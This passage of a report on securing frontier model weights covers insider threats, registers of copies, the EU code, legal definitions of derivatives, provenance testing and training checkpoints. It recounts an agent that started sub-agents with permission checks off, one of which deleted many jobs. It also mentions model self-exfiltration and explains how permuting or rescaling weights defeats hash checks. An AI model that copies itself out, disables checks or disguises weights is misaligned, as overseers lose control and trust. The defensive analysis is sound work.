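# What a frontier AI lab would have to inventory: checkpoints, derivatives, backups and reproducible recipes

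## Model weights, insiders and the duty to keep a register

A model register is an AI developer's record of what each copy of its models contains, where it is stored and who is responsible for it. The inventory is the information security work of compiling that record and checking it against what is stored on the developer's machines. It matters most when the potential thief is an insider, who is already past most of the defences that keep outsiders away.

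### What the weights are

A neural network like those behind Claude or ChatGPT computes its answers by passing numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network text, measures how far its predictions are from the text that actually follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights hold nearly everything the network has learned.

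To run the model, an operator also needs a description of the network's layout, a table that turns text into numbers, and software that does the arithmetic. These are much smaller than the weights, and open-source projects publish working versions of the software.

If a model has one trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's own weights as "multi-terabyte". To run the model, the operator must load the whole file into the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips on which models train and run. If each accelerator holds 192 gigabytes, the weights alone need at least eleven of them (2,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 10.4), with more for working values. Cloud companies rent out such machines by the hour. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of accelerators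 for weeks or months, and whoever takes the finished file avoids that expense.

Holding the file also differs from having access to the model, because a lab that serves a model over the internet can log requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to a commentary on the company's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model by revoking a key.

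Many safeguards are also separate from the weights file. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and differ in that Fable 5 runs behind a wider set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have the less guarded product as well. Labs also train models to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights themselves, but anyone who has the file can gradually remove those refusals with further training.

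### Insiders

An insider is a person, or an AI agent, with authorized access to the lab's systems. An outside attacker has to break in, and somebody could notice at each step. A researcher who loads a model to test it, or an engineer who moves one to a new cluster, does much of what a thief would do, but with permission and often every week. Copying a model also leaves the original in place and the service running, so no colleague finds anything missing.

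*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* retells an incident from the company's August report that shows how much detection can depend on something going missing. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents touched any weights. But if one of them had copied a file instead, the jobs would have carried on and nobody would have had the same reason to look.

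Anthropic's February report defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have standing access to the systems that handle model weights or who may request temporary access. The term is misleading because the definition doesn't consider skill. It covers a new hire who may request an hour's access but not a brilliant security engineer with no route to those systems.

Anthropic says its stronger tier of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), can stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company, including those that work by compromising an insider. Anthropic therefore makes no promise to stop the people for whom a register would be most useful.

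Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, which is a real obstacle to an insider acting alone. How well this works depends on how carefully the second employee checks each request. Anthropic's experience with reviewing a coding agent's commands is discouraging, because staff review appears weak even against harmful commands with simple disguises, probably because almost every command is harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but most of them will be harmless too.

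It is less clear who counts as an insider. According to the same report, Anthropic serves its major models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. It also serves Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Employees of those companies presumably administer at least some of the machines. Read literally, Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider could include a cloud administrator with persistent access to systems that process weights, though that person is an outsider in the everyday sense. A register has to cover these clouds under either definition. The report's appendix on weight security gives no figure for how many people have such access, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

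AI agents complicate the count further, because they work with credentials that employees give them and a lab may run a great many at once. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. Anthropic also argues there that it would catch a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company, known as self-exfiltration. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this argument unconvincing as an assurance about future models.

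### What an inventory is for

The most basic use of an inventory is to find every copy of a model. A lab may keep the main copy behind strict controls while an evaluation team keeps another on a less secure research cluster, and a thief will go for the second. The security team can only tighten the controls on that copy if it knows the copy exists.

A register also records which person or team is responsible for each copy and why they hold it. Access logs alone are not enough because so much insider access is lawful. A log may show that an employee read a file, which the employee may well have had permission to do, but only a record of purpose and responsibility can settle whether the employee had a reason to keep a second copy for six months. When the employee leaves, the lab can use the same record to identify the copies that someone else must take over or delete.

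With those entries in place, the lab can notice a copy that should not exist, which is the register's most direct use against insiders. Stealing weights means making an extra copy, so nothing goes missing and a stock count that looks only for shortages would not detect the theft. On a cluster full of large files, an extra 2 terabytes may look like ordinary research unless the lab can check it against a list of expected copies. However, the lab can only search machines it controls. If the extra copy is on a drive in somebody's home, the register can at best help afterwards, by narrowing down which copies could have been the source and who could reach them.

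The last use of the register is to support deletion or recall. A lab that wants to retire a model, stop using a data centre or take its weights back from a partner has to know where to send the instruction to delete or return each copy, because missing even one would defeat the purpose.

### The duty in the European code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a duty to keep a register of model weights. Appendix 4.2 covers "unreleased model parameters". Its first objective is that a signatory can account for every stored copy of the parameters, wherever it is. To do this, the signatory should keep "a secure internal registry" that lists each device and location holding a copy.

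The term "unreleased" appears in Commitment 6, which lasts until a model's parameters are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them. This suggests that a model's parameters are still unreleased if millions of people use it through a website but cannot download them.

The registry covers "stored" weights, which most naturally means copies on disks and in backups, not copies loaded into the memory of the accelerators that run the model. The code deals with loaded copies elsewhere, for example where it discusses hardware that shields data during computation. Its wording is slightly inconsistent, because another objective concerns "temporary storage" and refers to non-persistent memory, so a cautious signatory might register loaded copies too.

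The registry also records less than the register described above. It lists devices and locations, but its wording does not require a lab to record which version of a model is at each place, who the custodian is or which model came from which. A lab could arguably satisfy the letter of the measure by recording that a storage cluster holds model parameters, even if the cluster held four hundred versions. Such an entry would do little to reveal an additional version, and the stated objective of accountability over all copies seems to call for more.

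Signatories may also replace the registry itself. Under Measure 6.2 they can substitute another measure for a listed one if it achieves the same objective, but they must justify the substitution in the model report they give to the EU's AI Office. They may also phase in protections as a model's capabilities grow.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable parameters. A thief gains little from stealing what a better free model already provides. Each time someone publishes a stronger model, some of the labs' older weights are no longer covered, even though the weights and the people who can access them haven't changed. A lab that stopped tracking these models would save some work but lose part of its record of where its newer models came from.

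The other way to end the duty is secure deletion, which depends on a good inventory. A signatory that deletes nine copies and forgets a tenth has not finished deleting the model, and without a register it has no good way to know that a copy remains.

Measure 6.1 requires signatories to define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to resist, including insiders. It does not specify which insiders, so it is unclear whether a goal could leave out everyone with access to the weights and still be adequate. Appendix 4.4 treats theft or sabotage by the models themselves as a form of insider threat, and calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters. A signatory must also make a first report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including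 the exfiltration of weights, but this duty does not apply if the lab never notices that the weights were copied.

The code is voluntary. Independent experts prepared it, and it was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's list of signatories, which it updates as signatures come in, has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the registry. That chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so most of the 21 signatures have no practical bearing on frontier weights.

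### Where the labs stand

The usual yardstick for the security of weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which set out five levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
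| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes this information to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) repeats "at or just below", while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both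 companies below level 3. These accounts all appear to be based on the *Financial Times* story, which Reuters could not independently verify.

RAND places insider threats at level 3, so a lab just below that level may fall short against its own staff as well as against foreign governments. Most of the coverage was about China, but the insider threat is more relevant to a register.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, especially for insider controls, because approval rules and custody records leave few traces that an outsider could examine. An assessor without access could easily miss good controls or assume ones that do not exist. But Anthropic's own statements are consistent with RAND's assessments. In February, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state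 attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept both groups out of scope and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets that bar.

Anthropic's February report also has an appendix that "inventories the AI models we serve, externally and internally". It has eight rows, some for a single product and others for whole categories, such as legacy models or models that Anthropic or its customers have fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). The appendix lists the services through which people reach each category, but not the number of copies. The report's ten "notable" security controls include limits on outbound data and a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, but they do not include a register. Anthropic does not claim the list is complete,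 and it has signed the European code, so it may well keep a register that it does not describe in public.

One row of that appendix was soon out of date. In February, none of the models Anthropic used only internally was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that it had no current plans to release it. An inventory focused on products would have missed Model 2's weights, which were the most worth stealing.

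Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, so more places could hold a copy of the weights. As the company closes off legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, for example by vetting customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from the American intelligence services to counter espionage by states.

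In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets a target of 1 January 2027 for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It wants comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development, and AI that searches them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. These records would cover activities, so the company would still have to build a register of copies from them or alongside them. Isolating the most sensitive work on separate networks would reduce the number of places to search, but after initial discussions Anthropic is sceptical that this is feasible within one to two years.

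## Deciding what counts as one item on the list

Before a lab can fill in a register, it has to decide what one line of it stands for. Suppose an engineer saves a new model as 40 files. A colleague quantizes it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run, and another team fine-tunes the original to draft contracts. The lab could fairly call the result one model, three models or about a hundred files. There are four plausible units of count, and each of them misses something:

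| Unit | What a count by this unit catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File | Exact duplicates, and any change to a stored file | The same weights saved in another way |
| Set of weights | Copies in a different format, split or order | The link between a model and versions with altered weights |
| Family, with its lineage | Fine-tuned, quantized and merged versions of one original | Which version is at which place |
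| Capability | Any model that could do the same harm, whatever its origin | Where the models are, and abilities that tests fail to bring out |

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, so a merged model has more than one parent. A lineage is therefore more often a network than a family tree.

### What a hash can match

Security teams usually identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from all of its bytes. With a good hash function, a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical, because different files practically never share a hash. However, a mismatch is almost no evidence that the files contain different models.

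Many harmless changes alter a model's hash. If one bit flips in one of a trillion weights, the model will usually behave as before, but its hash will be completely different. If an engineer saves 16-bit weights in a 32-bit format, every value stays the same, but the file doubles in size and gets a new hash. Large models are split into several files, called shards, and saving the same weights in 20 shards instead of 40 produces 20 hashes that match none of the old ones. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA* that each shard in the common safetensors format starts with a header listing the names, number formats and shapes of the blocks of weights inside. Renaming one block changes that shard's hash.

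The lab can handle these cases by hashing the values instead of the files. A program loads the weights, converts them to one standard format, puts the blocks in a fixed order and hashes the result. This works as long as the values and their order within each block stay the same, but a model's values can be reordered without changing what the model does, and that changes the hash.

### The same model with every number moved

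A small example shows how. Take a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is the sum of the two hidden values, each multiplied by an output weight. The second column below swaps the two hidden units:

| | Original | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| First unit's input weights | 2, −1 | 1, 4 |
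| Second unit's input weights | 1, 4 | 2, −1 |
| Output weights | 3, −2 | −2, 3 |
| Hidden values for inputs 3 and 1 | 5, 7 | 7, 5 |
| Output | 3×5 − 2×7 = 1 | −2×7 + 3×5 = 1 |

All six stored numbers have changed, but the output is the same for these inputs and for any others, because the layer adds the same two terms in a different order. (On real hardware, rounding may change the last digits.)

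The layers in current language models are more complicated but have the same property. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write a common type of layer as f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a fixed function applied to each number and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For any reordering π of the hidden units, replacing G with πG, U with πU and D with Dπᵀ leaves f(x) unchanged, because the reverse reordering in D cancels the reordering in G and U. Even ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the lab cannot simply hash every order of a full-sized layer.

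Rescaling has the same effect. In the example, doubling the first unit's input weights to 4 and −2 and halving its output weight to 1.5 changes the hidden value from 5 to 10, but the unit still contributes 15 to the output. According to *FNF* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting language models, reordering and rescaling together can disguise a model from any method that compares weights directly.

An insider could therefore defeat a hash search with a short script. But a rearranged file alone is not a sign of theft. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a standard program for converting Llama-type models to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, reorders some rows in the attention layers. Their tool has to undo this before comparing the models.

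It makes sense to treat two files as the same item if one can be converted into the other with no change to the values beyond reordering or exact rescaling. Quantization rounds the values and discards information, so a quantized version is a separate item, linked to its parent. The parent is usually easy to identify. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a roughly 4-bit version of the model Mistral-7B with its 16-bit parent, the similarity between the two models' weights was 0.998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, it was 0.003.

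### Testing whether two models share an origin

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a less orderly way than rounding does, so recognising a fine-tuned model takes a statistical test. The test Zhu and colleagues built relies on the fact that hidden units start in an arbitrary order, which ordinary training doesn't change. Unit 700 in a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 700 in the model it came from, while in two models trained separately by different labs, those units are no more alike than any other pair.

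The simplest version of the test shuffles the hidden units of one model 99 times and measures its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, so two unrelated models would produce this result one time in a hundred. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other, checks how closely the pairs follow the original numbering, and combines the results across layers.

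Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-weight Llama architecture, which make 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster versions gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. The tests worked even for Llemma, which was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), 37.5% of the number used to train its ancestor Llama 2.

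These tests fail if someone shuffles the units after fine-tuning, so the researchers designed another for that case. Each hidden unit in the layers described above computes two values, one from G and one from U, and a shuffle has to move both together or the model breaks. The program matches the units of the two models once by their G values and again by their U values. If the models are related, the two matchings agree however the units are ordered. This test also identified every related pair, and it still worked when the researchers replaced any one of a fine-tuned model's 32 layers with a layer trained from scratch.

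The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so a cut-off of 0.001 would wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in a thousand. A lab that compared 400 unrelated models with one another would have 79,800 pairs and get about 80 false alarms. It could choose a far stricter cut-off, since related pairs score so close to zero. But for the shuffle-proof test, there is no proof that the false alarm rate stays accurate at such strict cut-offs, and 141 pairs are too few to check.

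All these tests need the weights of both models, so a lab can run them on anything on its own machines but not on a suspicious model that somebody else runs behind a website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a program that needs only prompts and replies. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and counts how often the first token of the suspect's reply matches the first token of each other model's reply. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 40% of prompts and no control model on more than 30%. If the gap is too large to be luck in the choice of prompts, the program reports that the two models are parent and child.

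On two collections totalling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model, the program found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of those it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more true relatives but also more false ones, because it began to pick up faint similarities between models that only had similar training. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported in the more varied collection were real.

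This evidence is weaker for a frontier lab than the percentages suggest. The largest models had 4 billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method on replies that someone had deliberately disguised. Two models that a lab pre-trained separately may share much of their training data, which is when false matches are most likely. A match is a good reason to investigate a suspect service, but it would be weak evidence for accusing an employee.

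Speed matters more when a lab has thousands of files to sort. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. It classifies the file as, for example, an exact copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune or a likely merge, or reports that the evidence is insufficient. On 15 public models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases that had one, with no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated or misleading candidates. The sample is small enough that a tool that missed one parent in five would still find all 13 about once in 18 attempts.

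Other methods give different kinds of answers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 derivatives to the correct one of six base families, which is useful for counting families but does not identify the version. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that lists all of a model's likely relatives at a chosen level of confidence. That suits a lab whose models have many close siblings. Heavy fine-tuning is still a problem for some methods. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based fingerprints showed clear drops in similarity on some extensively fine-tuned models.

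Tests on weights also cannot detect distillation, even with better statistics. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, so the new model may acquire many of the old one's abilities without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues define such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir exclude distillation from what their tool can detect. A lab that wants distilled models on its list has to record them when it makes them or look for similar capabilities. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has studied how to measure whether a modified model's behaviour has changed enough to make it a new model, for example by comparing its capability profile or its answers to individual questions with the original's.

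### Where the law has drawn the line

Governments have also had to choose a unit, and their choices vary with the purpose. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added AI model weights to its export controls, under classification number 4E091. The abstract in the Federal Register limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that it covered the "parameters" of advanced models, which the rule defined by how they were trained. The unit was therefore the learned numbers, whatever file held them. The rule also applied to cloud companies that helped foreign customers with training. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, warns that weights are likely to cross borders because they are digital.

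The control never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the bureau began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and told its officials not to enforce it. The bureau promised a formal notice and a replacement.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closest to a definition that a register could use. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model derivative" could be:

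- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes made after training that did not involve fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning that used at least that much computing and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model. The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every derivative they controlled, which they could hardly do without a list.

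The definition puts exact copies and altered versions under one name, but a lab needs to know whether it has two copies of one model or two different models. Read literally, the price condition in the third item also leaves out a fine-tune that cost $1 million, and removing a model's refusals can cost much less than that. The drafters may have meant the price to apply only to the upper limit, and the fourth item would cover some cheap fine-tunes anyway, but a lab should not copy the wording into its own rules.

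SB 53, its successor, has no separate term for derivatives. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a lab pre-trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and uses another 2×10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model. The lab therefore has to keep a running total for each line of descent.

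SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". It leaves developers to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The law's definitions may change, because a state department must recommend any updates to "frontier model" and related terms by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

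The EU counts all versions of a model as one model, at least for the original developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer later does to it is part of the same model. The Commission took this broad approach because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

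Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for the most advanced class of models is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴, which is 30 times lower than in this example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

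The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must write the documentation, but it would be a poor guide to a model's origin. Llemma's additional training came to more than a third of Llama 2's, yet the independence tests still easily detected its connection to Llama 2. The guidelines' treatment of control is more useful to a lab. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model. The developer normally keeps those weights, so it should list the customer's version in its own register.

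In 2026 enforcement changed more than the definitions did. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises newer answers from the Commission's AI Office, which tie responsibility for a modified model to the degree of change and to who has operational control. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the computing thresholds among the year's priorities, so a register should store the amount of computing, not just whether a model was above or below a threshold.

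### A usable entry

The set of weights is the best unit for protecting against insiders. It is narrow enough to show which version is at each place, and saving a model in another format doesn't add an item to the list. The entry should still include the other three units: the family links the item to its parents, the capability gives a basis for ranking, and the files help identify each copy. The example entry below is for a quantized version of an imaginary model.

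| Field | What the lab records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | A permanent number that nobody reuses | 0417 |
| Description | Architecture, number of weights, number format and size | 1 trillion weights, 4 bits each, about 0.5 terabytes |
| Parents and method | Every parent's item number, and how staff made this item from them | 0398, quantized |
| Family | The pre-training run or runs from which it descends | Run 12 |
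| Training compute | Operations for this step and in total | 0; 2×10²⁶ |
| Weight fingerprint | A sample of weights for comparison with unknown files | Taken on 3 March |
| Release status | Internal, served to customers, or downloadable | Served to customers |
| Capability | Results and date of the latest tests for dangerous abilities | None of its own; see 0398 |
| Harm tier | The tier, the reason for it and the date of the last review | 1, inherited from 0398 |
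| Copies | For each copy: place, file hashes, purpose, custodian, approver, and dates of creation and planned deletion | Research cluster B, 10 files, speed tests, head of serving, delete by 1 February |
| Last check | The date and method of the last comparison with the actual files | 30 November, all hashes matched |

An item can have as many lines for copies as it needs. If the serving team moves the model to a second cluster, the team adds a copy to item 0417 and does not create a new item. If someone fine-tunes the model, the result gets its own number and is recorded with 0417 as its parent.

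A matching hash identifies a file immediately. If no hash matches, the security team can compare the unknown file with the recorded fingerprints before trying slower tests. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints take up about 1.5 megabytes each for 7-billion-weight models, so storage should not be a reason to leave them out of the inventory.

### Ranking items by the harm their loss would do

A lab with several hundred items cannot check them all equally often, and many of them would be of little use to a thief. It can rank each one by what somebody could do with it, after removing its safeguards, that they could not already do with the best downloadable model. SB 1047 offers a workable definition of the worst outcomes. Its "critical harms" include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties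 or at least $500 million of damage. They exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Three tiers follow from this:

1. The lab cannot rule out that the item would materially help someone cause a critical harm.
2. The lab can rule that out, but the item is more capable than any downloadable model, so its loss would mainly help competitors or less dangerous criminals.
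3. The item is no more capable than a model that anyone can download.

An item without test results of its own should take the tier of its parent, and a merged model should take the highest tier among its parents. This prevents a dangerous model from moving to a lower tier because someone saved a new version and nobody tested it. Neither trained refusals nor a smaller file size should lower an item's tier. A thief can remove the refusals, and a smaller file is easier to steal. Item 0417, at 4 bits per weight, is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit version but may be only slightly less capable.

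The security team should deal with every tier 1 copy before anything in tier 2, and within each tier it should start with the copies that the most people can reach. The lab might compare tier 1 copies with the register every day and tier 3 copies every few months.

Tier 3 items still need an entry because they may be the parents of models in higher tiers. The lab should review the tiers whenever it gets new test results or another developer publishes a stronger model. New results can move an item up or down. If an item moves up, for example because testers found a better way to draw out an ability that earlier tests missed, every untested descendant should move up with it.

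## Counting the checkpoints of a training run

The example entry for item 0417 traces the model back to Run 12, an imaginary pre-training run. A real run of that size saves the model thousands of times before anyone uses it. Each save, called a checkpoint, contains a full set of weights, so a register that lists only finished models leaves out most of what a thief could take.

### Why runs save so often

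Labs save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. Thousands of accelerators train the model in lockstep, so one failure usually stops the whole job, and the lab loses all training progress since the last checkpoint. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours.

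Frequent saves reduce the loss from each failure, but training may have to pause for each save. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes choosing the interval that wastes the least time overall. A standard approximation gives the answer. If each save pauses training for s seconds, the lab saves every T seconds and failures come M seconds apart on average, the share of time wasted is about s/T + T/(2M), because a failure falls on average halfway between two saves. The waste is smallest when T = √(2sM). With Llama 3's rate of unexpected failures, this gives:

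| Pause for each save | Best interval between saves |
|---|---|
| 269 seconds | 41 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds |

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports the first two pauses, which are save times before and after an improvement by the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, a Chinese developer. The team settled on saving every 48 minutes while training Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model. Its cluster had about 2,000 accelerators, compared with Meta's 16,000, so it probably failed less often. Save time fell ninefold, but the share of training time spent on saving fell only threefold, which suggests that the team also began saving about three times as often.

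The shortest pause comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that saves after every training step, even on more than 16,000 accelerators. Faster saving therefore tends to add checkpoints to the register.

Engineers also go back to old checkpoints on purpose. Sometimes the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, suddenly jumps, and they return to a checkpoint from before the jump and skip the data that seems to have caused it. Restarts split one ByteDance job on 1,000 accelerators into 28 separate runs over 10 days. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers may also repeat several training steps to check that the new version gives exactly the same loss.

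Because a run can restart from an earlier checkpoint, a step number alone does not identify a checkpoint. A lab may save step 40,000 twice, and the two saves will hold the same weights if the engineers restarted only to check their code, but different weights if they skipped some data. The register should identify each checkpoint by run, restart and step, and record which checkpoint each restart began from.

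Evaluation teams also need checkpoints to see whether the model is improving. Other teams start new branches from them, for example to train the model on longer documents or to try different kinds of post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

### The path of one save

A checkpoint passes through several places before it reaches permanent storage. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe the route in another ByteDance system:

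1. Each accelerator copies its part of the model into host memory, the ordinary memory of the machine it sits in. Training then continues.
2. Background programs turn the numbers into files, which they hold in an area of host memory that works like a disk.
3. Other programs upload the files to a storage system that spans many servers. They split large files into pieces, and the storage system joins the pieces again.
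4. The machines confirm that every part has arrived.

Saving a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 accelerators took 51 seconds and paused training for 0.59 seconds. Each accelerator's process wrote three files: one for the model, one for the optimizer (the program that decides how far to adjust each weight) and one for other settings. With the files that track the training data and a master index, a single checkpoint came to about 27,000 files. At 4,320 saves, the total would exceed 116 million files, so no lab could keep a useful register by hand with one line per file. The master index is a better starting point because it lists every part and its location.

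ByteRobust adds copies during training by keeping recent checkpoints in the host memory and on the solid-state drives (SSDs) of the training machines. Each machine also holds a backup of another machine's part of the checkpoint. If a machine fails, the job can restart without fetching terabytes from remote storage. If each step takes 20 seconds, about 390,000 versions of the model pass through host memory in 90 days, though new versions keep replacing old ones. Han and colleagues' TierCheck works similarly but also sends full checkpoints to remote storage. It deletes the copies in memory only after the remote copy is complete, so the same checkpoint is in three places for a while.

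These local copies could leave the cluster on a broken machine's drive. ByteRobust removes suspect machines quickly, sometimes eight at a time. In a cluster of 1,200 machines that share the training state evenly, eight machines would hold about 1.3% of it, including the backups they keep for others. A thief would need parts from many machines to assemble a model, but staff should still wipe the drives before sending them for repair. The shared storage system deserves much more attention because it holds every part in one place.

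Newer methods make it harder to separate one checkpoint from the next. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a post-training system that saves only the layers that have changed by more than a set amount, which reduced the total size of the checkpoints by up to 22.6 times. To recover, the system combines the latest saved version of each layer, so the restored model may never have existed at any point in training. A folder that appears to hold only part of a model can therefore supply a complete one when combined with older folders. The register should list the folders needed to rebuild each set of weights and treat them as one item.

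### How large a checkpoint is

Most of a training checkpoint is not the model's working weights. Han and colleagues set out the usual sizes for Adam, a common optimizer:

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16 bits each | 2 | 2 TB |
| More precise master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of recent gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
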